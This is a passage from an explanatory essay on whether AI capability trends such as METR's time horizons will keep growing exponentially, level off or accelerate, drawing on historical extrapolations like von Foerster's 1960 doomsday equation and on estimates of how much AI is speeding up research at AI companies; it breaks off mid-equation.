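Critics have mostly objected to extending the trend from computing to other fields. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that such regularities are not physical laws and can stop holding. They expected progress in understanding intelligence to slow as the subject became more complicated, however cheap hardware became. Kurzweil replied that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of unpredictable events. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, describe a gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

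The reply explains how a total can be steadier than its parts, but physicists trust thermodynamics because they have tested it under many different conditions. Kurzweil's evidence comes from one history of computing, during which investment and demand mostly grew.

Kurzweil's longer charts, which run from the origin of life to the personal computer, are weaker evidence. They plot the shrinking intervals between major milestones, but the biologist PZ Myers objected that people list recent events in much finer detail than ancient ones. A list compiled that way would show acceleration even if nothing had accelerated. According to *Technological Forecasting*, a wiki entry that names Kurzweil as a leading advocate of exponential models, another problem is that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential.

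Kurzweil answers that difficulty by arguing that a new S-curve will begin before the old one flattens. Something like this happened after 2005, when chip designers who could no longer raise clock speeds put many processors to work in parallel, an arrangement that suits neural networks very well. This continued the growth in total computation but not in the speed of a single processor, and a forecaster in 2004 could not have used the law of accelerating returns to determine which of the two trends to extend.

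## Exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic curves

A trend that has so far been straight on a logarithmic plot can stay straight, flatten towards a ceiling or bend upwards. These shapes differ in how the growth of a quantity $x$ depends on its current level.

| Shape | Equation | Growth rate relative to $x$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | $dx/dt = rx$ | stays at $r$ |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | $dx/dt = rx(1 - x/L)$ | falls from $r$ to zero as $x$ nears the ceiling $L$ |
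| Hyperbolic | $dx/dt = a\,x^{1+1/k}$ | rises as $x$ rises |

While $x$ is far below $L$, the term $x/L$ is close to zero and the logistic equation is almost the same as the exponential one.

### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

The solution of the logistic equation is

$$x(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}},$$

where $t_m$ is the inflection point. At that moment $x$ has reached half the ceiling, and its yearly gains stop growing and begin to shrink. Long before $t_m$, the curve almost coincides with the exponential $E(t) = L\,e^{r(t-t_m)}$. Writing $x$ in terms of $E$ gives

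$$x = \frac{E}{1 + E/L}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{x}{E} = 1 - \frac{x}{L}.$$

The percentage by which a logistic curve is below its initial exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, and at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below.

A single time-horizon estimate can be off by a factor of 2. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If that model had been exactly at an inflection point, the initial exponential would have predicted 640 minutes, which is inside the interval.

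The next table compares two logistic curves that start on the same exponential. One has a ceiling of 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) and the other 10,000 hours (about five working years). If the exponential doubles every four months, the rows are about 13 months apart.

| Exponential (hours) | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
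| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

In the second row the curves differ by about 9%, which is too little to detect in METR's data. By the fourth row they differ by a factor of 10.

Fitting a curve to many models helps because independent errors partly cancel. But errors that affect all the strongest models, such as overestimates of how long the hardest tasks take, don't cancel and could hide the start of a slowdown.

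Forecasters can sometimes find the ceiling from something other than the curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander gives the example of an epidemic, which also follows an S-curve. The first weeks of case counts aren't enough to predict how many people will eventually catch the disease, but someone who knows how fast it spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are susceptible can work it out. For AI, nobody knows what corresponds to the number of susceptible people.

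### The sigmoid test of February 2026

Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve when they introduced the time horizon, and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) by fitting a logistic (sigmoid) curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

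If the inflection point falls on that date, the curve's ceiling is twice its level that day. GPT-5 came out two months later and had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks METR then used. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, the ceiling must be below 276 minutes, or about four and a half hours.

The early inflection point depends partly on how one measures the errors of the fit. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 20% miss is about 28 minutes for GPT-5 and one minute for the first GPT-4, so after squaring, the miss on GPT-5 counts several hundred times as much. Their sigmoid is therefore fitted almost entirely to the last handful of models. It had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR hadn't chosen its curve to minimise that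 quantity. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

They also proposed a second model to explain why a plateau would come. In it, a system's horizon is the product of its base abilities, which come mostly from pretraining, and a boost from reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the exponential that METR saw was two S-curves in succession. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

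Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about technologies that multiply each other's effects. If three such technologies each grow at the same rate until they saturate, the total grows at three times that rate at first, at twice that rate after one saturates, at that rate after the second does, and not at all after the third. So a fixed set of technologies that all start together produces longer and longer doubling times. METR's fits instead give shorter doubling times the later the starting year. The fitted two-part model can reproduce some of this speed-up, because reasoning enters the model only in late 2024.

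The paper's claims are inconsistent in strength. In the abstract, Ge and colleagues deny that the data support exponential growth even over short periods, but in the text they call continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint" and the sigmoid an equally plausible alternative. They write that they weren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They also note that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and they ask others to check the curves against later models.

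According to FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a think tank's blog post, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". But the new models could count as evidence against the paper's curve only once someone had measured them. METR later estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours.

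Twelve hours is well above a ceiling of four and a half, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about seven hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts below that, at 5.3 hours, so this measurement alone didn't rule out the simple sigmoid. Later measurements of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos and about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, available in September 2026, did rule it out.

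The two-part model's predictions held for longer but also failed. METR's trend, which doubles every seven months, reaches about four hours in early July 2026 if it starts at 50 minutes in February 2025. If the two-part model was near that level, with reasoning at about half its ceiling, its prediction could roughly double only once more, to about eight hours. The same 55% adjustment raises that to about 13 hours, a third of GPT-6 Astra's horizon.

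METR's exponential, with its seven-month doubling time, was the curve Ge and colleagues criticized, and it also fell far short of GPT-6 Astra's horizon. Progress was faster than either the sigmoid or the exponential predicted.

Ge and colleagues predicted that progress would level off unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and left it to the wider community to judge whether to expect one. The much faster fall in OpenAI's losses from February 2026 is not a very convincing candidate. It could count because their model assumes that pretraining had become too expensive to keep improving, but benchmark scores showed no matching break. The larger problem is that they didn't define a breakthrough in advance. If anything that keeps the curve rising counts as one, no later model could disprove their forecast.

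Their objection to Kwa and colleagues still stands. Fifteen noisy measurements couldn't show either that the inflection point was far away or that it had passed.

### Plateaus that came late, and one that came

Alexander gives this paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted a plateau too early, and gives second place to official projections of solar power. According to charts by A. E. Hoekstra that Alexander cites, successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly solar panel installations would level off, but they kept growing. The International Energy Agency, which publishes the *Outlook*, presents its projections as scenarios under stated policies, not as forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single edition, but it doesn't explain why the misses were nearly always in the same direction.

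Alexander's third case is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. He notes that South Korea's rate may recently have flattened, while those of Colombia and Chile are still falling. A birth rate can't drop below zero, so the UN's demographers were right that the decline would end, but this didn't help them predict when.

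Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often people call a plateau too early. He also describes a plateau that did come. The official airspeed record rose from 1,004 km/h in 1947 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, doubling about every ten years. An American SR-71 reconnaissance plane raised it to 3,530 km/h in 1976, and that record has stood since. If the doubling had continued, the record would be roughly 200,000 km/h in 2026, five times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

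Before the plateau, the speed record had seemed to rise continuously because jets took over when propellers reached their limits, and engines that worked partly as ramjets then took over from ordinary jets. No other engine replaced those, although rockets could go faster. The rocket-powered X-15, an experimental plane that a bomber released in mid-air, had exceeded 7,000 km/h by 1967. Alexander attributes the plateau to the limits of ramjets and a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. He thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted it, but they would have needed facts about engines and budgets that aren't in the speed records. When nobody understands a trend, he assumes it will last about as long again as it already has.

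In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticises the reaction to METR's result for Mythos with a different comparison. A baby doubles its weight in its first four months, but anyone who expects this to continue until college commits what Marcus calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A newborn of 7.5 pounds that kept doubling every four months would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday, well before college.

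The comparison with a baby's growth shows that doubling can't continue forever, but it doesn't help us predict when AI's will stop. We know roughly where a baby's growth will stop because we have seen billions of people grow up, but we have no earlier AI industry that reached maturity to compare with. A baby's growth also slows early, with the second doubling of its weight usually taking more than a year, whereas the doubling time of METR's time horizon has become shorter.

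Marcus is also certain that horizons will never reach 580 times the age of the universe, a figure from a joke extrapolation that was circulating at the time. Reaching it from Mythos's 16 hours would take about 52 doublings. But GPT-6 Astra was only two doublings away from a one-month task, and the fact that the fifty-second doubling is impossible is no evidence about the next two. His better argument is that other obstacles might stop the trend sooner, including shortages of chips and energy and the difficulty of extending methods that rely on formal checking to less formal problems.

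### Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}.$$

The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 26 months, the next ten take nine, and all later doublings happen in the remaining five months.

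The starting level doesn't appear in this sum, so a horizon of one minute and a horizon of a thousand hours would both become infinite after 40 months. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and its starting level affects when it reaches any given height.

The time a hyperbolic curve takes to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens. If the first doubling takes four months, that time is 40 months with 10% shortening, 80 with 5% and 200 with 2%. Small differences in the fraction therefore matter, but early data don't determine it well. With 10% shortening, the first three doublings take 10.8 months, compared with 12 on an exponential with a constant four-month doubling time. After 10.8 months the hyperbola is only 22% above the exponential, which is less than the uncertainty of METR's estimates. The forecasting model behind the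 scenario *AI 2027* gave weight to growth of this kind.

The general formula for a hyperbola is

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k},$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which it becomes infinite. A doubling always uses up the same share of the time left until $t_0$. That share is a tenth if $k$ is about 6.6 and a half if $k$ is 1. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, something must break the pattern before $t_0$, but the formula contains no information about what that will be or when it will happen.

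### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic extrapolation appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot called it "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They argued that most animals grow more slowly as they become more numerous, because they compete, which leads to a logistic curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming hunger and disease, and might therefore grow faster. The three fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and obtained

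$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population on the curve doubles each time about half of the remaining years have passed. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, according to the curve, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

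The exact day was partly a joke. The fitted date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years. According to the report from *Science* reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster chose a Friday the thirteenth near the middle of that range, which was also his birthday. The 5.5 years covers only the uncertainty in the fitted constants, on the assumption that the population would keep following a hyperbola.

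The table below gives the year in which the world's population reached each round number and the formula's value in the middle of that year.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.81 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.56 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.72 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.76 |
| 2011 | 7 | 12.0 |
| 2022 | 8 | 41.6 |

For three decades the formula predicted too few people. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. In the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than most demographers' projections, according to a report in The Independent summarised in bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). The historian Alan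 MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the formula lost its accuracy around 1993.

So the critics of 1960 were right that the trend would end, but they expected it to end sooner than it did. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote two years after the paper appeared that it would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but that took about thirty years.

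The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the population itself. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by 33%, compared with 27% under the formula. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by only 25%, compared with 33% under the formula. A hyperbola needs a growth rate that keeps rising, but the actual rate had peaked in the 1960s. The population stayed above the formula's prediction until the 1990s only because of its earlier lead.

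The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, according to a UN figure cited a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Population had fallen below the hyperbolic curve, but not because of war, famine or lack of space. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960.

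Cohen's criticism fits the equation better than it fits the whole paper. The paper's subtitle said that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The paper ended by discussing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for keeping the population constant, and noted that this would require cutting the birth rate roughly in half. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected limits on population growth to take effect. MacEachern (2026), who studied von Foerster's papers, finds his intentions less clear in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, partly because he seriously defended the article against critical letters and never wrote about population again.

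The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted by Slashdot, calls the equation's failure a warning against "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". This was harder to see in 1960, when the curve fitted two thousand years of estimates and nothing in the fit showed that recent growth was exceptional. Demographers pointed out at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but the formula had already been wrong for three decades when it reached that limit in mid-2025.

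## What produces the trend: spending, chips, feedback and decisions

Von Foerster's formula failed because people had fewer children, and this showed in the growth rate long before it showed in the total. Someone extending an AI curve can likewise look at what produces the growth. The main inputs are how much companies spend on compute, how much compute a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use it. Researchers multiply the three and call the product effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method needs half the compute to reach the same ability.

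### How fast the inputs grow

Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent \$433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a yearly rate of nearly \$40 billion. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. Compute per dollar has grown much more slowly, by about 35% a year according to Epoch AI's earlier estimates for AI chips.

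Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, infer from METR's time horizons that it grows about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

If spending grows 3-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, effective compute grows by 3 × 1.35 × 3.5, or about 14-fold a year. The three contributions add together on a logarithmic plot, so spending provides about two fifths of the slope, cheaper compute a tenth and better algorithms almost half. These shares are rough, partly because much of the spending goes to serving customers. If spending stopped growing and the other two inputs kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would grow 4.7-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from about three months to more than five. Progress in capability could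 therefore slow even if every method behind it still worked.

### A model of a compute slowdown

The other two inputs probably wouldn't carry on unchanged, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues put this into a model with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

$Y$ is METR's 50% time horizon, $C$ is the compute used for training, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $E$ is the compute used for experiments. The constant $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and $\lambda$ measures how much additional experiments help.

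Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $E^{\lambda}$ grows faster than $A^{\beta}$, algorithmic progress speeds up until the two grow in step, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down until they do. So the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. Whitfill and colleagues also argue that $F$ is a power law with some exponent $\gamma$. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate $g$, the horizon then grows at the rate

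$$\gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

Everything in front of $g$ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The estimated exponent $\gamma$ was 0.454, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't consider two families decisive evidence.

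They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, reported in the press in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% reliability, and seven years later than the simple trend at 80% reliability. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The levelling-off may be a sign of diminishing returns to scale, which would lengthen the delays. A version of the model that includes diminishing returns delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

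GPT-6 Astra reached a one-week horizon in September 2026, earlier than the seven-month trend implied even with no slowdown. This is consistent with the claim that less compute would mean slower progress. But if the compute-based model is right about the causes, either compute grew faster than before or its effect strengthened. The model also deliberately excludes the possibility that AI speeds up progress by doing research itself, since it treats compute as the only limit on research into algorithms.

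### Money, power and chips

Anthropic's spending can't keep quadrupling every year for long. Starting from \$40 billion in 2026, it would exceed \$10 trillion in 2030 and the output of the whole world economy around 2032. Its growth must slow by then, and could slow much sooner, for instance if investors lost confidence.

The companies' revenue has also grown quickly so far. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Combined growth can speed up like this even if each company grows at a steady rate, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total every year. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold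 a year, and another starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it accounts for most of the revenue.

Electricity supply is harder to increase than spending. If a company triples its compute every year while its chips become 40% more energy-efficient, it needs about 2.1 times as much power each year. Starting from one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, it would need 21 gigawatts after four years, or about 4% of average electricity use in the United States. New power stations and grid connections often take longer than four years.

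The supply of chips depends on TSMC and a few other firms. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. A developer can rent spare chips within weeks, but getting ten times as many requires building data centres, and another tenfold increase may require new factories. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that growth in compute would slow for this reason.

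### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

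The trend steepened when developers began training models to reason and letting them use more compute while answering. So an acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. Finding out whether it is requires looking at the research inside AI companies.

METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

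METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to check METR's explanation of the acceleration.

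The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or its earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration isn't real.

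The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. Anthropic had reached a similar number before METR's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's public statement in August, that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, with the private version, whose central estimate was just below 2. By METR's calculation, one indicator in the private report implied 1.97. METR and Anthropic were looking at the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

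METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Most important for extrapolation, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

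### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Her calculation starts from effective compute, of which better algorithms provide only a part. Suppose they originally provided a share $s$ of the slope, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For the whole slope to double, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor $m$ that satisfies

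$$sm + (1-s) = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

If $s$ is a half, $m$ is 3, and if $s$ is two thirds, $m$ is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Progress on algorithms depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour must increase by a factor of $m^2$, which is between 4 and 9, to make progress $m$ times as fast.

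Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies could offset this by hiring and buying more compute at the usual rate. At the doubled pace, that isn't enough, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold. She compares it to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than a team of ten.

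In July, Kwa (2026), also of METR, had estimated the speed-up from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff were merging, which was eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output in a simple economic model is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times its old level. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the model assumes, but it is too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Correcting for that with a rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment lowers it to about 2.

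Kwa calculated that a doubling of research speed needs researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. This looks much lower than Cotra's figure, but he was asking about the speed of research with the available compute, and she was asking about total progress, part of which comes from training compute that hasn't sped up. He used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

$$\text{research speed} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}.$$

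To make research three times as fast, the same formula requires a labour speed-up of about 7, well inside Cotra's range.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to her estimate. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer. When METR (2026) tried to update that result, it thought programmers had probably become faster with AI, but its data gave only very weak evidence of how much.

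### Compute for experiments as a rival explanation

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he explains why he changed his mind. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly didn't, because a company whose researchers become much more productive has a strong reason to let them run more experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

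He also doubts the size of the labour speed-up. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its AI models. The faster labour would multiply research speed by $7^{0.55}$, or about 2.9, and cutting compute to 9% of its level would divide it by the same factor. On similar assumptions, the company would also rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose the models. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

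OpenAI asked its own researchers questions like these. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3. This is weaker evidence against Cotra than Tadepalli suggests, because the survey measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so their total gain from AI must be larger. Still, for the total speed-up to reach 7, GPT-5.2 alone must have made researchers more than five times as fast.

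In a second post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If AI multiplies labour by $K$ and the company responds by multiplying its research compute by $K$, research speed rises by a factor of $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$. Labour accounts for 55% of that rise on a logarithmic scale. If labour and compute together make up METR's 80%, AI's share is 55% of that, or 44%.

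This version requires a lot of extra compute. If research has to go three times as fast, $K$ is 3, and Anthropic's experimental compute must have risen to three times its trend level within about a year. Its total spending was already growing fourfold a year, so much of the increase would probably have had to be diverted from training or serving customers. That is possible, but we can't tell from total spending whether it happened. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how the company allocates compute, and values of that measure since 2025 would help a lot to settle the dispute.

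Even a complete record wouldn't settle how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also helped cause that increase. Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasting, since a company can copy software far more easily than it can obtain another threefold increase in chips.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

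Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully automating its own improvement. For this automation to make progress ever faster, each improvement in AI must lead to a larger one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which makes AI more capable.

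An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues contains an equation that makes the three stages precise. With labour $L$ added to their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency satisfies

$$\frac{1}{A}\,\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{L^{\alpha\lambda}\,E^{(1-\alpha)\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

Now keep experimental compute $E$ fixed and assume that AI does the research, with the amount of labour growing as $A^{\varphi}$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\varphi\alpha\lambda - \beta}$, so progress keeps accelerating if

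$$\varphi \times \alpha \times \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

The three factors correspond to Davidson's three stages. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as von Foerster wrongly expected of population. Below 1, progress gradually slows again, though possibly from a much faster starting pace.

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues take $\alpha$ to be about 0.67 and $\lambda/\beta$ about 0.95. With these values $\varphi$ has to exceed 1.57, so every doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to roughly triple the research labour that AI supplies. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the rest of the increase would have to come from each copy doing better research. The estimates of $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ are very uncertain, and modest changes could move the product $\varphi \cdot \alpha \cdot \lambda/\beta$ above or below 1.

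Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first stage a lot, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought far more research labour than he had expected. The findings count against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute, but they don't test the more moderate view that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He also thinks the third stage is slightly stronger than before. He concludes that an explosive acceleration has become more likely but "could still go either way". His argument makes an exception for the case in which experimental compute also sped up, which Tadepalli thinks happened.

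### When people make a prediction come true

Every input in these models depends on people deciding to spend money, build factories or hand research over to AI, and those people read predictions. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped fulfil it.

Moore's law benefited from this effect. A new generation of chips needs printing machines, chemicals, design software and factories from many firms, which all have to start work years in advance. In 1992 the American chip industry began to write a shared roadmap of what each future generation would require, and it became international by the end of the decade. The roadmap marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, so researchers could see where to concentrate. A firm that planned for the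 shared date could expect its suppliers and customers to be ready too, and expected to lose business if it planned for a later one. Moore came to describe his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

However, coordination could keep a trend going only while there was still a physically feasible way to continue it. The roadmap's 2001 edition projected clock speeds of more than 20 gigahertz by 2016, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at between 4 and 5 gigahertz.

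The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His main example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. The rumour was false when it started, and the depositors' response made it true. Merton also described the opposite case, in which people's response to a prediction stops it from coming true. In 1936 he had suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent that misery.

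Predictions about AI can help make themselves true or false. Investors who expect the trend to continue pay for the compute that keeps it going. Governments that expect AI to reach a dangerous level of ability within two years may try to stop companies from getting there.

A published prediction can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let $p$ be the published prediction and $R(p)$ the outcome after people react to it. The prediction is correct if $R(p) = p$. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that such a value exists if the outcome always lies within fixed limits and $R$ is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the prediction changes the outcome only slightly.

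Suppose a forecaster announces that AI will reach some level in $p$ months, with $p$ between 0 and 48. The shorter the time announced, the more governments slow development down, so that the level actually arrives after

$$R(p) = 48 - \frac{p}{2}$$

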